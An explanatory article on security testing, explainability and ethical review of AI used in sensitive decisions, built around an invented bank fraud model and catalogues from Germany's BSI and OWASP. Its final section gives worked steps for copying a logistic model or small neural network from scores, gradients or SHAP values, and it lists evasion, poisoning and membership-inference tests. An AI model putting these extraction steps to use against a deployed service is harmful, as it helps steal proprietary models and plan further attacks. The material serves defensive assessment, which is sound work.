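# Explainability and ethical review in security assessments of AI for sensitive uses

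## What a security assessment covers, and what explainability and ethical review add

A security assessment of an AI system systematically examines how someone could attack it, what they could steal or alter, and whether its defences suffice. The practice comes from ordinary software. Machine learning models complicate it because their behaviour comes from training data rather than rules a programmer wrote.

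Many such models now inform decisions about people. Police forces use them to match faces, banks to grant or refuse credit, and armies to find targets. These are sensitive applications, uses in which an error or misuse can seriously affect someone's rights, safety or access to essential services. Assessors of these systems must also address explainability and ethical review. Explainability is the degree to which someone can account for a system's outputs in terms that a given audience can understand and use. An ethical review is a documented judgement of whom a system may benefit or harm, whether there is good reason to use it, and who is responsible for it. Both can conflict with security. An explanation may reveal the model or its training data, and a confidential assessment may hide the ethical findings along with the technical ones.

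### A security assessment, step by step

Suppose a bank buys a model from a software supplier to flag loan applications for fraud. The model reads the application form and the bank's own records and produces a score between 0 and 1. Anything above 0.5 goes to a fraud officer, who usually refuses the loan. (The bank and all its figures are invented.)

The assessor begins by identifying the assets worth protecting. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) lists data, computing power, tools, system components, staff and money among them. For the bank, the assets include the model, the past applications in its training data and the money a fraudster would steal. Each needs some mix of confidentiality (only people entitled to the information can see it), integrity (nobody has tampered with it) and availability (it works when the bank needs it). *Threat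 Modeling for AI* (2025) recommends starting with the assets and then looking for the weaknesses that endanger them, instead of starting with a list of known attacks.

The assessment next considers possible attackers. A fraud ring wants loans, and a competitor of the supplier wants a copy of the model. A bribed employee could serve either. These attackers differ mostly in access. The ring sees the application form and the bank's answer, while the employee may see the training data.

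The assessor then maps the attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker can send something to the system or get something from it. At the bank, these include the online form, the payslip upload field, the connection to the supplier's server, and the feed of confirmed fraud cases that the supplier uses for retraining. They also include the refusal letter, because it reveals information.

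The team then tests the system against attacks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, has published a common vocabulary for attacks on AI, and others publish lists of tests. In an evasion test, the team submits a fraudulent application and changes one field at a time until the score drops below 0.5. In a poisoning test, it tries to insert false "honest" labels into the retraining data. In a model extraction test, it sends thousands of made-up applications and trains a copy of the model on the answers. In a membership inference test, it tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which here would reveal that the person once applied for a loan. *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (Galinkin, 2022) adds attacks on the system as a whole, such as inputs designed to use as much energy and computing time as possible.

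Ordinary software flaws matter as much. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find their weaknesses. In one video-processing application, an attacker could use a doctored video file to exploit an outdated component and gain access to internal resources, without involving the AI model.

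The assessor estimates how likely and how damaging each weakness is, the bank chooses its defences, and a manager accepts the remaining risk in writing. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), writing for the research organisation MITRE, say the defences should match the level of risk. Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*, spread them over the whole life of a system, from design to operation. Some risk always remains, and Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the aim as making a successful attack cost more than the attacker would gain.

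### What the assessment can miss

Suppose the bank's system passes every test. Its model has learned to associate a short time at one's current address with fraud. That association holds on average, but people who have just moved to the country have also spent little time at their address. Among 10,000 honest applicants, the model flags 120 of the 1,000 recent arrivals and 180 of the other 9,000. The security report can correctly state that the system wrongly flags only 3% of honest applicants, even though it flags honest recent arrivals at six times the rate of other honest applicants (12% against 2%).

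No attacker was involved in this case, and every component did what its designers intended. According to Khlaaf, this is usual in safety engineering, where a system can cause harm while meeting its specification. Galinkin gives an example from security, a public dataset for training malware detectors that records the language of the computer on which each program was built. A developer could conclude that Chinese is a warning sign and build a filter that blocks legitimate software and websites for Chinese speakers.

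The refused applicants have a separate problem. Their letter says only that the application "did not meet our criteria". This wording is excellent from a strict security standpoint because it reveals almost nothing, but the applicants cannot tell whether the bank misread a payslip or holds an old address, so they don't know what to contest.

### Explainability, interpretability and transparency

People use explainability, interpretability and transparency loosely, and sometimes in opposite senses. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for financial supervisors, ties explainability to why a model produced an output, and interpretability to how its inner workings arrived there. It notes that NIST uses the two terms the other way round. A short decision tree is interpretable because anyone can follow its branches. A large neural network is not, though someone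 may still be able to explain its outputs after the fact. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) defines transparency as the level of information a system provides about its internal workings and its training data. The bank could publish the model's entire source code without helping the applicant understand the decision.

Explanations can also be global or local. A global explanation covers the system as a whole, and *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) compares it to the leaflet in a box of medicine, which lists doses and side effects. A local explanation covers one output, such as one applicant's score. Two kinds of local explanation often come up in disputes over sensitive applications.

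Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. SHAP, a common method, uses a calculation from game theory. For example, a bank applicant might have five months at the current address and a payslip from an employer the bank does not know. The average score across all applicants is 0.10. Knowing only the address raises the expected score to 0.30, knowing only the payslip raises it to 0.20, and knowing both raises it to 0.60. The address adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, and SHAP averages these to get 0.30. The payslip adds 0.10 or 0.30, averaging 0.20. The two contributions sum to 0.50, the difference between this applicant's score and the average. LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records their scores and fits a simpler model to the results.

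A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as "We would not have flagged your application if you had lived at your address for 14 months instead of 5." In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) say people can use such explanations to understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. Readers can understand the example without mathematics, but it leaves out a good deal, including the payslip and any reason why 14 months should matter.

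Neither kind of explanation is certain to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that small changes in the data can produce drastically different explanations and that there is no accepted measure of a correct one. Galinkin cites experiments in which a modeller kept a biased classifier and made its explanations look innocuous, and others in which explanations raised users' confidence even when they were wrong. An assessor who accepts the supplier's explanations without testing them may end up worse informed than one who has no explanations.

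### Five audiences

*"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) argues that an explanation that serves one person's purpose is useless to others. Papers differ in how they divide the audiences for explanations. *Meaningful XAI* lists data scientists, operators, affected citizens, and a single group of regulators, judges and auditors. De Laat's *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (2017) distinguishes oversight bodies, affected individuals and the general public. For sensitive applications, five audiences are worth distinguishing.

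| Audience | In the bank's case | What they need to know | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | The refused applicant | Which facts counted against me, and are they correct? | After the decision |
| Operator | The fraud officer | Should I act on this flag? | Before the decision, within minutes |
| Assessor | The tester or reviewer | What does the model rely on, and do its explanations match? | Before launch and after each change |
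| Regulator or court | The financial supervisor, or a judge in a discrimination case | Who decided, on what grounds, and was it lawful? | During an inspection or dispute |
| Public | Journalists, voters, future applicants | What is the system for, and how often is it wrong about whom? | Throughout its use |

The fraud officer with a queue of cases needs two or three decisive facts, and *Meaningful XAI* observes that too much information makes a local explanation less useful. But the assessor wants the full attribution for thousands of applications. Sometimes the bank can explain little to either of them. In a British survey of financial firms cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because they had bought models from someone else.

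### What ethical review asks

Even if the law allows the bank to use address history, an ethical reviewer still has to ask whether preventing fraud with the model is worth wrongly flagging 12% of honest new arrivals, whether fraud officers can overrule the model in practice, and who is accountable to the people affected by its mistakes.

A privacy assessment covers what personal data the bank collects, how long it keeps them and who can see them. A bank can handle addresses properly and still draw an unfair conclusion from them. Galinkin makes this point about data management in general, and wants reviewers to trace how data become a classification as well as where they are stored. The two reviews can also conflict. If the bank protects privacy by not recording who has recently immigrated, nobody can calculate the gap between 12% and 2%.

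Some rules call for a form of ethical review known as an impact assessment, a written analysis of a system's likely effects on people. A serious review must be able to reject a system, and Galinkin uses not using AI at all as the reference point.

Much of the method for such reviews comes from information security. Galinkin, who works at the security company Rapid7, starts from security professionals' admission that they cannot prevent every breach, and adapts four of their practices. A design review traces where data come from and what happens automatically after a prediction. Threat modelling, which normally covers how outsiders could harm the system, is extended to how the system could harm its users. Penetration testing, in which a trusted team attacks the system, covers the whole product as deployed, because a later processing step may correct a model's bias or make it worse. Incident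 response requires a plan for what to do if a harm is discovered and the system has to go offline, how to find the cause, and how to make amends. For the bank, the fallback might be fraud officers reading a sample of applications by hand. Galinkin concedes that the question of who owes what to the people harmed remains open, and that the approach assumes the organisation wants to find its own failures.

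### Should security teams assess ethics?

*Crucial Concepts in AI* (2024), from the security company F5, calls transparency and explainability critical but says that neither is a security concern. The British government made a similar separation in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the institute would not focus on bias, which other programmes in the department were addressing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected to the change in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The institute studies grave misuse of advanced models, such as help with chemical weapons, so its work is only loosely comparable to that of a bank's security team. But the same reasoning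 applies to both, that specialists do better with a narrow remit, provided that someone else covers the rest.

Khlaaf makes a stronger argument than the division of labour by distinguishing security, which protects a system from its surroundings, from safety, which protects the surroundings from the system. Security methods start from an adversary, and the bank's treatment of recent arrivals involves none. Security teams' scoring schemes rate the severity of vulnerabilities, and even those scores are subjective. Borrowed security terms can also mislead. In security, "red teaming" tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack, but AI developers use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs. A board that reads "red-teamed" in a report may therefore believe that the testing established far more than it did. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) also assigns unintended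 harm and deliberate attack to different fields with different tools.

Cisco (2025) puts security and safety into one risk framework, with fairness and transparency under safety. Microsoft's red team also tests for both security and safety, imitating ordinary users as well as hostile ones. To check an image generator for gender bias, its testers wrote prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without stating anyone's sex, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

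The best argument for joint assessment is that the evidence overlaps. To look for ways to evade the model, the bank's testers change one field at a time and log the scores. The same log shows how much address history affects the score. A separate ethics team would have to negotiate its own access to the supplier's model and repeat much the same queries. The remedies also interact. Putting reasons in the refusal letter gives attackers information they can use, and dropping address history for fairness may let more fraud through. Assessors need both the security and the ethics findings to weigh these trade-offs.

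Sharing evidence with other reviewers does not qualify a security tester to say whether 12% is tolerable. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that security flaws are usually reproducible and easy to grade, whereas the responsible AI harms they test for are subjective and hard to measure. Khlaaf insists on separate concepts but still allows threat modelling to be part of a larger safety assessment, with the work divided among specialists in policy, law, engineering and security. The sensible arrangement is probably for reviewers to share evidence and make separate judgements. A narrow security remit is then defensible, but only if the other reviewers exist and have access to the model.

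### Four reasons for secrecy

Whoever does the assessing, someone will ask to keep part of the results closed, and four reasons come up again and again.

The most familiar reason for withholding details of a model is to protect the supplier's trade secrets. A company that sells a fraud model does not want competitors to learn how it works, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that its reluctance to disclose this can obstruct even an independent check that a bank's regulator requires.

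The fear of gaming is that people who know the criteria will adjust their behaviour to beat them. De Laat contrasts predictive models with hotel rankings. A hotel that learns that cleanliness counts can only respond by cleaning its rooms, which is what everybody wants. Predictive models rely on indicators, which can change while the things they stand for stay the same. A fraudster who learns about the 14 months will type in an older address. An honest applicant's repayment record is much harder to fake, so the strength of this reason varies from one input to the next.

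The third reason is the privacy of people in the data. Publishing the training set would expose earlier applicants' finances to strangers, which they never agreed to. De Laat therefore concluded that, for now, only oversight bodies should have full transparency. This is a reasonable default, but it depends on an overseer that is able and willing to inspect the system. A bank trying to hide an embarrassing error rate would also cite trade secrets, gaming and privacy.

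Among sensitive uses, national security is the hardest to test from outside. Tomsett and colleagues imagine a model that helps a military commander recognise a target. The person it identifies would want to know how to avoid detection, which no army will explain. In the same scenario, a tribunal later examines the order to engage, and it cannot judge that order without knowing what information the commander received from the system.

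## Test catalogues from Germany's security agency and OWASP

An assessor who wants to add explainability and bias to a security assessment can start from published test catalogues, which list what to check and what evidence to collect. Several already cover both topics alongside robustness and data protection. Two notable publishers are Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the national cybersecurity agency, and OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. Their catalogues leave a lot up to the tester.

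### AIC4: the supplier decides how much to explain

BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021) is a voluntary set of criteria for AI services that a provider runs in its own cloud and rents to customers. An independent auditor examines the service against the criteria and writes a report, which customers use in their own risk analysis. BSI's FAQ page on AIC4, *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, lists the areas the criteria cover: security and robustness, performance and functionality, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability, and bias.

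The two explainability criteria, EX-01 and EX-02, require the provider to "systematically analyse the need for explainability" and, if it finds a need, to take suitable measures. The provider therefore decides whether anyone needs an explanation and how good it has to be. BSI acknowledges that this gives providers a lot of influence over what the criteria mean in practice, so it asks them to be especially open about the procedure. The audit report must record the need, the measures and their limits.

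If the supplier of the bank's fraud model hosts it in the cloud and commissions an AIC4 audit, the entry on explainability might state that fraud officers need to know why an application scored above 0.5, that the service shows them the three inputs with the largest SHAP values, and that these values are approximate and are not given to applicants. An auditor can confirm that the analysis exists and that the screen shows three inputs. Establishing that they are the right three is much harder, and BSI calls how far explainability can be audited an open question. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), an audit can provide formal oversight of a system that nobody can explain well, although good explanations make the audit more effective.

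BSI makes the customer responsible for judging whether an AI service's explanations are adequate. A provider may rent the same image classifier to a photo library and a police force, and it cannot write one explanation that suits both. That is a reason to let the provider decide how much to explain, but it also leaves the provider badly placed to judge how much explanation the police need. Under BSI's approach, a bank that uses an AI service to refuse loans has to decide whether the documented explanations are good enough for that purpose, and it bears whatever risk remains. The refused applicant has no role in this process. BSI also warns that an audit report does not by itself show that a service's explainability or bias is acceptable for a given use.

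Using an auditor also lets the supplier keep its secrets. Customers usually cannot inspect a supplier's safeguards, so the auditor examines the processes and controls and gives them written findings. The bank can learn that the explanations have known limits without receiving the model. This is a decent compromise if the auditor is competent and the report is complete. But BSI does not choose the auditors or receive or review their reports, so the customer has to notice any omissions.

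AIC4 covers bias more narrowly than its list of areas suggests. BSI says it has "no mandate to make statements on ethical or moral issues", so the catalogue covers bias only where it affects information security. The bank model's reliance on address history both harms recent arrivals and helps fraudsters who lie about their address. Under BSI's definition, an auditor would examine the fraud risk but could leave out the harm to recent arrivals.

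Suppliers may describe the result more generously than BSI does. Cognigy's *The 7 action areas for auditing according to AIC4*, published by a company that sells conversational AI, says that meeting the bias criteria leads to equal treatment of users regardless of origin or dialect. Customers would do better to rely on BSI's description. For wider ethical questions, BSI treats AIC4 as a complement to ALTAI, a list of self-assessment questions from an EU expert group, and notes that auditors cannot formally check the answers. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), also an assessment catalogue, likewise places AIC4 alongside a separate framework for AI ethics.

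BSI has decided not to update AIC4 while international work on test criteria continues. The catalogue was written with methods such as random forests and deep neural networks in mind, used to classify images or process text.

### The 2025 criteria for finance

BSI's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, published on 2 June 2025, is closer to the bank's needs. BSI wrote it to help banks and insurers across the EU apply the AI Act, and it suggests methods for technical tests and document checks. d-fine, the consultancy behind the catalogue, counts almost 100 criteria in ten areas. They cover transparency, traceability and fairness as well as security and robustness. Each criterion comes with requirements, suitable test methods, possible tools and references to the relevant rules.

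An assessment begins with a questionnaire. According to *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills*, a summary by the consultancy Iason, the answers tailor the evaluation to the system, and either the institution or an external auditor can carry it out. This is an improvement on AIC4 for sensitive applications, because the assessment starts from a particular system in a particular industry. But the choice of tests then depends on how the questionnaire is answered. A bank that assesses itself could describe its fraud model as "decision support" because an officer formally refuses the loan, even if officers follow the model's flag nearly every time. An external assessor should compare the answers with the officers' record before accepting the resulting list of tests.

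The finance catalogue also goes further than AIC4 on fairness. ADVISORI's *Strategic AI governance in the financial sector*, another consultancy's guide, describes BSI as requiring methods for measuring bias, defined thresholds and documented strategies for reducing it. The bank's report would then have to include the gap between 12% and 2%. If the bank had set a rule in advance that no group's rate of wrongful flags may exceed twice another's, the model would fail, because one group's rate is six times the other's. Someone still has to choose that limit, which is an ethical judgement even when it appears in a technical table.

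BSI publishes fairness criteria although it has no mandate on ethics. Its Centre of Excellence for Artificial Intelligence, set up in 2019, covers fairness and non-discrimination as well as security. The agency has probably taken on fairness because it is now partly a matter of legal compliance, which a security agency can help to test without taking a moral position of its own.

BSI has produced a similar catalogue for AI in the German federal administration. *New BSI Criteria Catalogues*, from the security consultancy usd, describes it as a non-binding guide covering systems from development to decommissioning. There is a good argument for making the administrative version the stricter of the two, because a refused borrower can try another bank, while a person dealing with a federal authority usually has no alternative.

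### OWASP's explainability test, step by step

OWASP has published two works on testing AI, which differ in scope. *AI security testing* concentrates on simulated attacks and is a chapter of the AI Exchange, a constantly revised online handbook that OWASP credits to more than 70 experts. The AI Testing Guide, which OWASP released in November 2025 and still classes as an incubator project, also covers matters that don't involve an attacker. In *owasp ai testing guide explained*, the training company Practical DevSecOps describes the guide as a combination of security, privacy and responsible AI. The OWASP repository contains 32 tests, sorted by whether they concern the application, the model, the infrastructure or the data.

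The test for explainability and interpretability is AITG-APP-14. The steps below follow *owasp-ai-testing*, in which the developer mastepanoski paraphrases the guide as instructions for AI agents, so the wording is not OWASP's. The examples use the bank's fraud model.

1. The tester requests explanations for the model's decisions. At the bank, this means the SHAP values for a sample of applications, including some that the model did not flag.
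2. The tester evaluates the quality and faithfulness of the explanations. An explanation that lists forty inputs with tiny values may be correct and still useless to a fraud officer.
3. The tester checks whether the explanations match what the model does. If an explanation blames the address, a change of address should change the score.
4. The tester assesses whether people without technical training can understand the explanations. A fraud officer can learn to read "address: 0.30", but an applicant needs a sentence.
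5. The tester verifies that there is an audit trail, meaning a stored record of each decision. The bank would need the input, the score, the explanation, the version of the model and the officer's action, because the supplier may have retrained the model by the time someone complains.

If the system fails, the remedies include feature importance scores, attention visualisation (a picture of which parts of the input the model weighted most), audit trails and explanations in formats that suit the user. mastepanoski gives no pass mark, so two competent testers could apply the test correctly to the same fraud model and still disagree about whether its explanations are "meaningful". A bank should therefore agree with its tester on the measure and the threshold before testing starts.

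Some of the useful evidence reveals almost nothing about the model. A report on explicability from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has separate parts for static and run-time explicability. The static part covers documentation of the system's purpose, the origin and quality of its data, and who is liable. The bank could give all of this documentation to a regulator, and most of it to the public, without helping anyone copy the model or get around it.

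### When passing one test makes another harder

In the guide's test for model extraction, AITG-APP-09, the tester tries to copy the model from its answers, looks for confidence scores and revealing error messages, and checks whether query limits hold. OWASP notes that an attacker who succeeds in copying the model can use the replica to work out further attacks. The remedies are to remove confidence details, restrict and monitor queries, and add statistical noise to the outputs.

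Suppose the bank wants to pass both tests. It adds feature importance scores to the system's responses to improve its explainability result, but removes details from the same responses to improve its extraction result. The remedies also conflict on confidence scores. Test AITG-APP-13 checks for designs that lead users to rely on AI too much, and mastepanoski lists displaying confidence scores among the remedies. One remedy under AITG-MOD-04, the test for membership inference, is to remove them. Each test has its own list of remedies with no references to the other lists, so a team that works through the guide in order could make a change for one test and undo it for a later one.

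Showing the fraud officer scores and explanations on an internal screen, while the public form returns only a decision, resolves much of this. However, it does not help the applicant, and a bribed employee could still see the explanations. It also does not resolve the hardest case, in which honest applicants and members of the fraud ring receive the same letter.

The test for content bias, AITG-APP-10, conflicts with extraction defences in another way. The tester submits equivalent queries with different identity markers and compares the results. For the bank, that could mean 200 pairs of honest applications that differ only in the time at the current address. If address history accounted for the whole gap in error rates, the tester would expect about 24 wrongful flags among the applications with a short stay and 4 among the others. But the test would send 400 near-identical queries in a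 regular pattern, which a monitor for extraction attempts should detect.

A cap on the number of queries interferes less with bias testing than pattern detection does. With a limit of 100 a day, the bias test takes four days, while an attacker who needs 10,000 answers has to wait 100 days or find more accounts. A pattern detector might block both on the first day. The bank can exempt its own testers, but a journalist or a consumer group would have to ask the bank for permission to investigate it.

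Explainability and bias testing, on the other hand, complement each other. The bank's form has no field for nationality, so a tester who only swapped in foreign-sounding names would detect no bias if the model doesn't use names. If an explanation gives the address a large value, the tester knows to vary that field.

The general procedure in *AI security testing*, a chapter of OWASP's other handbook, offers part of a solution because it ends with a retest of the system after the fixes. A team could extend that step by rerunning the explainability and bias tests after every security fix, and the security tests after every new explanation. Under a rule in the chapter's section on AI agents, testers should report the threats they did not test, because gaps in coverage are findings too. This rule would suit any of these catalogues.

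Retesting shows what a change has made worse, but somebody still has to decide whether to accept it. The *checklist explainable ai* from Hogeschool Utrecht, a Dutch university of applied sciences, covers this decision in an entry on the trade-off between explainability and other requirements "such as security and intellectual property". It lists a business analyst, a model developer and a model owner beside that group of questions. For a sensitive application, the list should probably also include someone who speaks for the people affected, since all three roles belong to the organisation that benefits from the model.

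### Mandatory, optional or a matter of judgement

None of these catalogues is itself a law. Once an organisation has chosen one, it meets quite different demands.

| Catalogue | When explainability comes in | Who sets the required degree |
|---|---|---|
| AIC4 | The analysis of need is mandatory; measures follow only if the analysis finds a need | The provider, after which the customer judges whether it is enough |
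| BSI criteria for finance | Transparency is one of the areas, and a questionnaire tailors the evaluation | The assessor, working from the answers and the criteria |
| OWASP AI Testing Guide | Whenever the tester includes AITG-APP-14 | The tester |
| OWASP AI Exchange, testing chapter | Outside its main scope, which is attacks | No one |

Audit frameworks from outside the security field can have the opposite gap. *A Framework for Auditing Multilevel Models using Explainability Methods* (2022) proposes five aspects for an audit: the model, discrimination, transparency and explainability, IT systems, and processes. However, it leaves the last two out of its scope. A bank that used only this framework would learn about the recent arrivals but might miss that an attacker could get in through the payslip upload field.

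It is reasonable for AIC4 to start with whether explanations are needed, because they cost money and sometimes weaken security. Its weakness is that the provider decides whether they are needed. It would be better to base that decision on how the system is used. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, reports that the Financial Stability Institute, which published the paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, wants explainability to be in proportion to how critical the use is and how complex the model is. A chatbot for internal use would need less explainability than a system with more at stake. The institute worries that strict rules would in effect ban the most advanced models and deprive banks of better tools for managing risk. Shostack + Friends, a security consultancy, applies the same principle outside banking and expects a medical decision system to meet a very different standard from one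 that recommends content.

Proportionality can also become an excuse, because complex models are the hardest to explain. If complexity lowers the requirement, a bank choosing between two models that perform equally well faces a lighter requirement if it picks the more opaque one. It would be safer to base the requirement on the stakes, and to treat a model's inability to meet it as a reason not to use that model.

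### Checking that an explanation is faithful

Whatever sets the required degree of explainability, someone has to check that the explanations are true. In the university lecture *Responsible AI by Design*, Rudzicz (2025) distinguishes faithful explanations from plausible ones. A fraud officer would find "The applicant asked for an unusually large loan" a plausible reason to suspect fraud, but the explanation is unfaithful if the loan amount barely affected the score.

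The standard tools all carry this risk. In its checklist *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, asks organisations to confirm that explanation tools will not give them a full picture of an opaque model, and that they have made this clear to staff and to the people who receive decisions. It also asks them to choose tools that closely approximate the system's logic. The Cloud Security Alliance's December 2025 scorecard rates faithfulness and comprehensibility separately, so a clear but wrong explanation cannot earn a good mark for both.

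A deletion test measures an explanation's faithfulness. The assessor removes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measures how far the score falls. If the explanation is faithful, the score should fall much further than it does when the assessor removes the same number of inputs at random.

Suppose the bank's model gives an application a score of 0.82, and the form has ten inputs. "Removing" an input means replacing it with a typical value, because the model cannot read a form with holes in it. With all ten replaced, the score is 0.10, the average for all applicants. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each input adds a fixed amount to the score regardless of the others:

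- time at current address: 0.30
- employer on the payslip: 0.14
- loan amount: 0.10
- income: 0.06
- purpose of the loan: 0.04
- the other five inputs together: 0.08

These amounts add up to 0.72, the difference between 0.82 and 0.10. The assessor does not know the individual amounts and has only two competing explanations. The assessor's own calculation ranks address, employer and loan amount highest, while the supplier's dashboard lists loan amount, income and loan purpose.

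| Inputs removed | Score afterwards | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Address, employer, loan amount (assessor's explanation) | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Loan amount, income, purpose (supplier's explanation) | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Three inputs at random, average of all possible choices | 0.60 | 0.22 |

The random figure is three tenths of 0.72, since each input has a three in ten chance of being removed. The supplier's explanation does slightly worse than chance. The model would still have flagged the application without the three inputs that explanation identifies, because 0.62 is above the threshold of 0.5, but it would not have flagged it without the assessor's three. The result also matters for the ethical review, because the dashboard left out address history, the input that disadvantages recent arrivals.

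A test on one application proves little, so the assessor would repeat it on several hundred and report the average size of the falls. The assessor would also report results for recent arrivals separately, since an explanation method may do well on most applicants and badly on a small group.

One weakness of the test is its replacement values. If it gives a 19-year-old applicant the typical 14 years at an address and a typical income, the resulting applicant may be unlike anyone in the training data. The score might then change because the application is unusual rather than because the input mattered. Drawing the replacement values from real applications with otherwise similar answers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

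### When explanation methods disagree

Two methods can give conflicting explanations of the same score even when both calculations are correct. This happens easily when two inputs carry the same information.

Suppose the form asks how long the applicant has lived at the current address and when they registered there. The model adds 0.30 to the score if either answer shows a recent move, and adds nothing more if both do. A large loan adds 0.12. An applicant who has just moved and wants a large loan scores 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.12 = 0.52, just enough to be flagged.

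A simple method removes one input at a time from the complete application. If either the time at the address or the registration date is removed, the other still shows the move, so the score stays at 0.52 and both inputs receive a value of 0. The loan amount receives 0.12. SHAP averages over the orders in which inputs can be added, so the two address inputs split the 0.30 into 0.15 each, and the loan amount again receives 0.12.

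The simple method ranks the loan amount first and gives address history no importance. SHAP ranks the loan amount last, behind both address inputs. Both results are correct because the methods measure different things. The simple method shows what would happen if only one answer were different, while SHAP divides the whole score among the inputs.

The result of a deletion test depends on how many inputs the assessor removes, so the test cannot settle the disagreement between the two methods. Removing only the top input favours the simple method, with a fall of 0.12 against 0 for SHAP, while removing the top two favours SHAP, with a fall of 0.30 against 0.12. Assessors should therefore repeat the test with different numbers of inputs and remove closely related inputs as a group. Here, the two address questions have a combined value of 0.30 under either method when grouped, so the methods no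 longer disagree.

In practice, related inputs are harder to spot than two questions about the same address. Income, occupation and postcode overlap in ways nobody planned, and an assessor may not know which to group. If methods still disagree after a reasonable attempt at grouping, the report should include both rankings. The test plan should specify the method, because a supplier who chooses it after seeing the results can pick one that makes address history look unimportant.

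The supplier may also have helped build the model. A survey by Baniecki and Biecek, which Live in the Future quotes, warns of manipulated evidence about a model's reasoning in high-stakes decisions. Because a developer can build a model to give reassuring explanations, an explanation alone is weak evidence. The assessor should run the deletion and bias tests on the version the bank uses, with applications the supplier has not seen, and keep the scores as well as the explanations.

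## Experiments on what explanations reveal to an attacker

The conflict between testing for explainability and testing for extraction matters only if explanations give attackers substantial help. Researchers have measured that help since at least 2018, mostly on models they trained themselves. The results vary greatly with the type of explanation, the model and what the attacker already has.

Explanations enlarge the attack surface because each answer carries more information. A bank that replies "refused" gives away very little per application. If it adds a score, the attacker gets a number, and a feature attribution for a ten-input form supplies ten more. Those numbers can help with model extraction, membership inference and evasion. (Applicants may also change their behaviour to lower a score, which is a separate problem.)

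### Copying a logistic model from one answer

A logistic model multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose a model has two inputs, weights of 2 and -1, and a bias of 0.5:

z = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The attacker knows the form of the model but not the three numbers. The service returns the score p and explains it with the gradient, a simple feature attribution that gives the rate at which the score changes with each input. In a logistic model, the gradient entry for each input equals p(1 − p) times that input's weight.

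The attacker submits the input (1, 1). The total z is 1.5, so the service returns a score of about 0.818 and a gradient of about (0.298, -0.149). The attacker then works backwards:

1. p(1 − p) is 0.818 × 0.182, or about 0.149.
2. Dividing the gradient by 0.149 gives the weights, 2 and -1.
3. The formula ln(p / (1 − p)) turns the score back into z, which is 1.5.
4. Since 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, the remaining 0.5 is the bias.

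One answer has revealed the whole model. An attacker who sees only scores needs three answers, because the model has three unknowns and each score supplies one equation. For example, the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) have scores of 0.622, 0.924 and 0.378, which convert to z values of 0.5, 2.5 and -0.5. The z value at (0, 0) is the bias, and subtracting it from the other two gives the weights.

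If the model has d inputs, the attacker needs d + 1 scores to copy it, but still only one if that score comes with its gradient. The gradient therefore cuts the number of queries from 11 to one for a ten-input form, and from 601 to one for a model with 600 inputs. Scores alone were enough to copy the model in both cases, so refusing to explain them only slows the attacker down.

SHAP values can be almost as revealing. If the service calculates them on z and treats the inputs as independent, each value is the input's weight times the input's distance from its average. An attacker can then recover the weights for any number of inputs by submitting two applications that differ in every input and comparing the explanations. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the SHAP value of x₁ rises by 2 and that of x₂ falls by 1, so the weights are again 2 and −1.

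### What Milli and colleagues proved for small neural networks

In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) extended the argument to neural networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. The network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs.

As long as the same units are active, the network behaves like a linear model and its gradient stays constant. When the input crosses the point where a unit switches on or off, the gradient jumps, and the jump reveals that unit's weights. For example, in the network 3·max(x₁, 0) + 2·max(x₂, 0), only the first unit is active at (1, -1), so the gradient is (3, 0). Both units are active at (1, 1), so the gradient is (3, 2). The difference, (0, 2), is the second unit's contribution.

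The attacker looks for these jumps along a random straight line, repeatedly halving an interval in which the gradient changes until it is so short that it probably contains only one jump. After finding all the units this way, the attacker solves a set of linear equations to determine their signs.

According to the theorem, an attacker can copy a network with h hidden units using a number of gradient queries proportional to h log h, regardless of the number of inputs, d. With high probability, the copy gives the same output as the original for every input. An attacker without gradients needs at least on the order of d × h predictions, because the network has about that many parameters and each prediction supplies one number. With 50 units and 1,000 inputs, that is about 50,000 predictions, while h log h is about 200 before constant factors.

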